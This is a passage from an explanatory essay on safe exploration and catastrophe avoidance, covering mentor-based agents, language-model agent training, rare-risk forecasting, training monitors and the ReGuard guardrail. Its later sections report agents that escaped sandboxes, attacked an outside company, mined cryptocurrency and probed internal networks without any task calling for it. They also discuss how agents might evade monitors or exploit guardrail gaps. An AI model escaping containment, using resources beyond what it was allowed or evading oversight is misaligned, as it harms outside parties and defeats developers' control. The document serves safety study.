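The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. For n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the theory allows about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The total is 1%. The same calculation for situations described by more numbers gives:

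| Numbers describing a situation | Steps on which the agent asks | Gap to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might do much better. But a camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for most robots within a realistic lifetime. The number of questions rises so fast because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of situations with examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing recordings of the mentor could considerably reduce the number of questions.

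Their follow-up paper extends the result to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible changes and no resets, where the agent also has to earn reward. It shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe under every possible definition of catastrophe must also reach states with about the same probabilities as the mentor, so the agent earns nearly as much reward. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this agent is only guaranteed to come close to the mentor's performance, not the best possible.

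Both results depend on measuring similarity correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size would wrongly treat the spots as alike, and the agent would not ask for help. The agent does not need to know L, but it needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations, and no method yet works every time.

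If a mentor is unavailable or too expensive, the agent could do nothing whenever it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves that this can work when some situations are close enough to familiar ones, but that when none are, the agent has no safe way to begin exploring. This approach also requires that doing nothing be harmless, as it is for a parked robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

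### Taking over in a state the fallback did not choose

A fallback policy may have a perfect safety record only because it never gets into difficult situations. Suppose a cautious driver never exceeds 2 m/s and starts to brake 1 m before an obstacle, which is just enough room to stop in a car that can slow down by 2 m/s every second. If a learner hands over to this driver at 4 m/s, 1 m from an obstacle, the car will crash because it needs 4 m to stop.

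The Atari experiments avoided this problem by using only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In ordinary Pong, the error that loses a point may come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looks wrong. SOOPER's test takes into account the state in which the fallback would take over, so with a good model it would hand over while there was still room to brake. Its theory also assumes that in every state the fallback's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy for the task. A policy trained only from ordinary starting positions may not meet this condition at 4 m/s.

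Plaut, Zhu and Russell compare the agent with what the mentor would have done in the situations the agent met. An agent could therefore steer into a situation where the mentor would probably fail too, and its failure there would not count against it. The follow-up paper avoids this problem by comparing the agent with a mentor who acts alone from the start. The guarantee still depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor's small risks on each step add up to a likely catastrophe, an agent that does equally badly still meets the standard.

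A mentor who acts can avoid a danger without knowing about it, whereas a supervisor who blocks actions has to recognise a danger to stop it. A driver who always takes the main road never crosses the weak bridge on the back road, even without knowing it is weak. As a supervisor, the same driver would see no reason to stop a robot from using the bridge. Kosoy's agent, which takes only actions it believes its advisor might take, would stay off the bridge. But if the agent ended up there anyway, the advisor's habits would be little help in getting off safely.

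Ebtekar and Cohen use this advantage in their Golden Handcuffs agent. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that every reward from now on will be −L, where L is large. If it gives this possibility a probability p, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)·p. It hands over to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, so with L = 999, a p of 0.2% is enough. Long experience of good rewards makes p small in familiar circumstances, but p rises again when something new happens.

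If L is large enough, the agent's own plans provably never cause a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it. This holds even if the mentors do not know that the event would be a catastrophe. But the required L doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event, and a larger L makes the agent hand over more often. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors could not. No computer could run the agent in its exact form.

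The guarantee helps only if the mentors never cause the catastrophe themselves, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how often real mentors could manage this. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

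## Language-model agents and small risks over millions of attempts

A language model can operate a computer by writing commands. A program runs each command and returns the output as text, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning on tasks like fixing a bug or looking something up. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes this training for an agent called ROME. In each round, copies of the agent attempt many tasks and a program scores each trajectory. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring trajectories more likely, and sends the new weights to every copy. The team trained ROME on over a million trajectories.

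Each attempt runs in a sandbox, a closed-off software environment that the system can discard and recreate. If the agent deletes every file, the damage disappears with the sandbox. The sandbox thus keeps the agent's surroundings nearly ergodic, as parents do for a child, provided that the agent's actions have no effects outside it.

### Exploring with a learned distribution

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. This random draw makes the agent explore without a separate ε. Since no token has a probability of exactly zero, the agent could in principle write any command, so its reachable set includes everything that any sequence of commands could do.

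Training on human text makes some of these commands far more likely than others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniformly random typing produces a particular 20-token command with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If a language model gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of one half, the chance is about one in a million. Over a million trajectories with one opportunity each, the agent has a 61% chance of writing that command at least once. In Deep Sea, the random agent was kept away from the bomb because reaching it took a long run of correct choices. A similar requirement gives much less protection here, because a language model has already learned which tokens tend to follow one another.

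The state space is also too large to list. It includes the files, the running programs, anything the agent can contact, and all the text so far, because the next command depends on that text. Just 20 tokens of text can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, so nobody can compute a safe set for such an agent by working backwards through every state.

### When risks rise together

The formula for independent risks still applies to a fixed model that answers separate queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. This gives an average of one harmful answer a day and a 63% chance of at least one on a given day.

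The assumption of a constant risk fails during training. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds of 1,000 trajectories, and each trajectory starts with a one in a million chance of an unauthorised action. If the first such action earns a high reward, the next update may make it more common in every copy of the agent. If the rate then jumps to one in a thousand, the average number of unauthorised actions per run rises from 1 to about 370. The chance of at least one is still 63%, because the rate jumps only after the first.

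The rate can also rise before the first incident if the agent earns rewards for similar but harmless behaviour. If the rate doubled every 100 rounds, the risk of an incident in the first 100 rounds would be only 10%, but the whole run would average about 100 incidents. The total risk is still at most the sum of the trajectories' individual risks, but each of those must be calculated for the weights in use at the time, because a rate that developers measure early in training may be far too low later.

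### Agents outside their test environments

A firewall alerted the ROME team to security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations coincided with particular trajectories, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had tried to access internal network resources and used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, though no task called for either. *Let It Flow* attributes these actions to reinforcement learning. The logs show that the agent took them, but not that rewards made them more common.

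In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had left their sandbox and were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. Copies of one model in a shared environment can fail together, whereas independent one-in-a-million failures would practically never coincide on this scale. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and strengthened its safeguards. On September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access reached an outside service, and OpenAI paused training again.

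OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. Later that month, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

In both cases, the true reachable set was larger than the designers believed. Based on their picture of the sandbox, they would have calculated a zero chance of effects outside it after any number of trajectories. The random walker's ban was also imperfect, but its failure rate was known to be 1%, whereas developers who don't know about a gap have no rate to put into the formula.

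### Forecasting behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A long record without accidents does not rule out rare ones. If a million trajectories pass without an incident and the incident rate is constant, that rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another million trajectories would have a 95% chance of at least one incident.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a method that gets more information from a small test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same query and counting how many show the behaviour. If the unwanted behaviour is a specific answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities,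 which takes much less computation. Two queries that both produced harmless answers in an ordinary test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion.

The method then looks only at the riskiest queries. It converts each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For high scores, it assumes that the fraction S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

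ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n queries should be roughly where S = 1/n, so its forecast score is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape.

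For the original probability p, this means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the probabilities start at 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 1% of queries and at 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest 0.1%. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast assumes it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
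|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no instance of the behaviour, but the riskiest of a million queries would produce it about once in 15 tries.

The same curve gives the aggregate risk, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once if the model answers each of n queries once. This is

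1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the formula for independent risks with a different probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. Using four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, they ran tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

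Across the range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on one forecast could be badly misled. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

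In a second experiment, on actions, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of choosing such an option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no set of instructions in the small test had pushed the probability above one half, the errors were 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent that can run commands.

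The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require a billion queries. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Users who adapt their requests to the model break this assumption, and so does an agent whose training leads it into new situations. Each training update also changes the elicitation probabilities, so developers would have to repeat the forecast during training. For an agent, a test with 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks takes 100,000 trajectories, up to a tenth of the number used to train ROME.

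### Making rare failures common enough to count

Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Repeated sampling becomes impractical when the probability of a harmful answer is very small.

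To avoid sampling so many answers, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, each with an average weight of 1/1,000. Their total weight of 0.05, divided by 500, gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000. In contrast, 500 answers from the original would usually include no harmful ones.

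This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires access to the model's internal activity and a reliable way to judge answers. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a true rate of one in a million will look like one in a thousand. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording may not apply to another. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling and is motivated by agents, since even a one-in-a-billion failure matters if a billion people run them.

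*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones. The method works on models that testers can only query from outside. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one. An extremely long answer then has a probability of one in a thousand. The method searches for new prompts within each group, so it never has to wait for a one-in-a-thousand event. It produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, but only for runaway length and repetition, which waste computing power. The estimates varied greatly with the distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

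### Watching the agent during training

Developers can use a forecast to judge that a run is too risky, but they need other safeguards to stop a dangerous action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company introduced after the July incident. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

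An agent can do a lot in an hour, so this system does more to limit how long an incident lasts than to prevent one. It works alongside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds training for better behaviour and safeguards that block actions. If a sandbox failed once in a thousand attempts and a monitor missed one escape in a thousand, both would fail once in a million attempts, but only if their failures were independent. An agent skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be more likely to evade the monitor.

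### A learned safety value for text

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as harmful or harmless and refuse the harmful ones. But refusing to act can be dangerous, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a risky action with a safer one. Like the quadrotor's safety filter, ReGuard uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but it learns the safety value from text instead of computing it on a grid.

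The margin ℓ(s) is again the distance to failure in the true state s, here to the nearest obstacle or road edge. ReGuard does not observe s directly. It works from z, a language model's internal representation of the text describing the situation. For each action a, it learns

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] },

where s′ is the next state, z′ is the next representation, and V(z′) is the highest value of Q available there. Q plays the same role as the quadrotor's V, but for a single action. If it is positive, the agent may proceed, and otherwise ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest Q.

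Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model to estimate Q. An action can be a whole sentence, so they treated each token as a separate choice. They allowed only tokens that were plausible under the original model, because optimising freely over 100,000 tokens would probably have produced gibberish.

### Driving and shopping with ReGuard

In the driving test, a vehicle had to pass obstacles without hitting them or leaving the road. The agent read a description of its position and surroundings and chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. The table shows how each system did when it made every decision itself. The first system had access to the vehicle's exact state, and the third learned from another language model's assessments of which actions were safe.

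| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a model's opinions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the filter with exact information and did much better than far larger general-purpose models. Pandya and colleagues also used it, without retraining, to protect three other language models, which raised the success rate of each. A guardrail that predicted only whether the *next* action would cause a crash did not help much, even when paired with a good recovery policy, because the vehicle was often already in a doomed state when the guardrail intervened.

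In a third test, the agent could only give advice to a simulated human driver. ReGuard's advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. But the researchers told ReGuard which action was correct, so the test mainly measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

The shopping test had doomed states too. The agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five $16 items and five $9 items. Removing the five $16 items leaves $45. If the agent removes a $9 item first, the total goes down, but the lowest it can then reach is $52, so the agent can no longer succeed.

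ReGuard succeeded with seven of the starting carts (87.5%), and the small model it was built from succeeded with five (62.5%), but there were only eight carts. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, with no safety training, perhaps because its training data included a lot about shopping.

### What a learned guardrail cannot guarantee

ReGuard's values are estimates with no proven limit on their error. In the driving test, it identified only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback would fail to recover, and approved the other 44%. It correctly identified 99% of safe actions.

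Exact values would not remove all risk either, because the equation averages over what might happen next. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a value of 1 and a 10% chance of leading to a doomed state with a value of −1. The average is 0.8, so the filter allows the action. The quadrotor's filter assumed the worst disturbance within its limits, so it would have blocked the action.

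The guardrail also covers only the failure its designers specified, and learning to avoid that failure requires a simulator that can show when it happens. Pandya and colleagues list both as limitations. A margin based on the price of a shopping cart would stay positive while an agent mined cryptocurrency. A simulator built from the designers' understanding of a sandbox would leave out the gaps they don't know about, so the guardrail could not learn to avoid them.

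A very low error rate may still be too high for a long training run. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one trajectory out of a hundred, and a guardrail stops all but one in 10,000 of these attempts. Over a million trajectories, one attempt gets through on average. If that attempt earns a high reward, the next update makes the action more likely in every copy of the agent, and the guardrail may miss it again for the same reason. Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard only with agents that were not learning. An agent that keeps learning may find and exploit the guardrail's gaps, as the Road Runner agent did with the Blocker.
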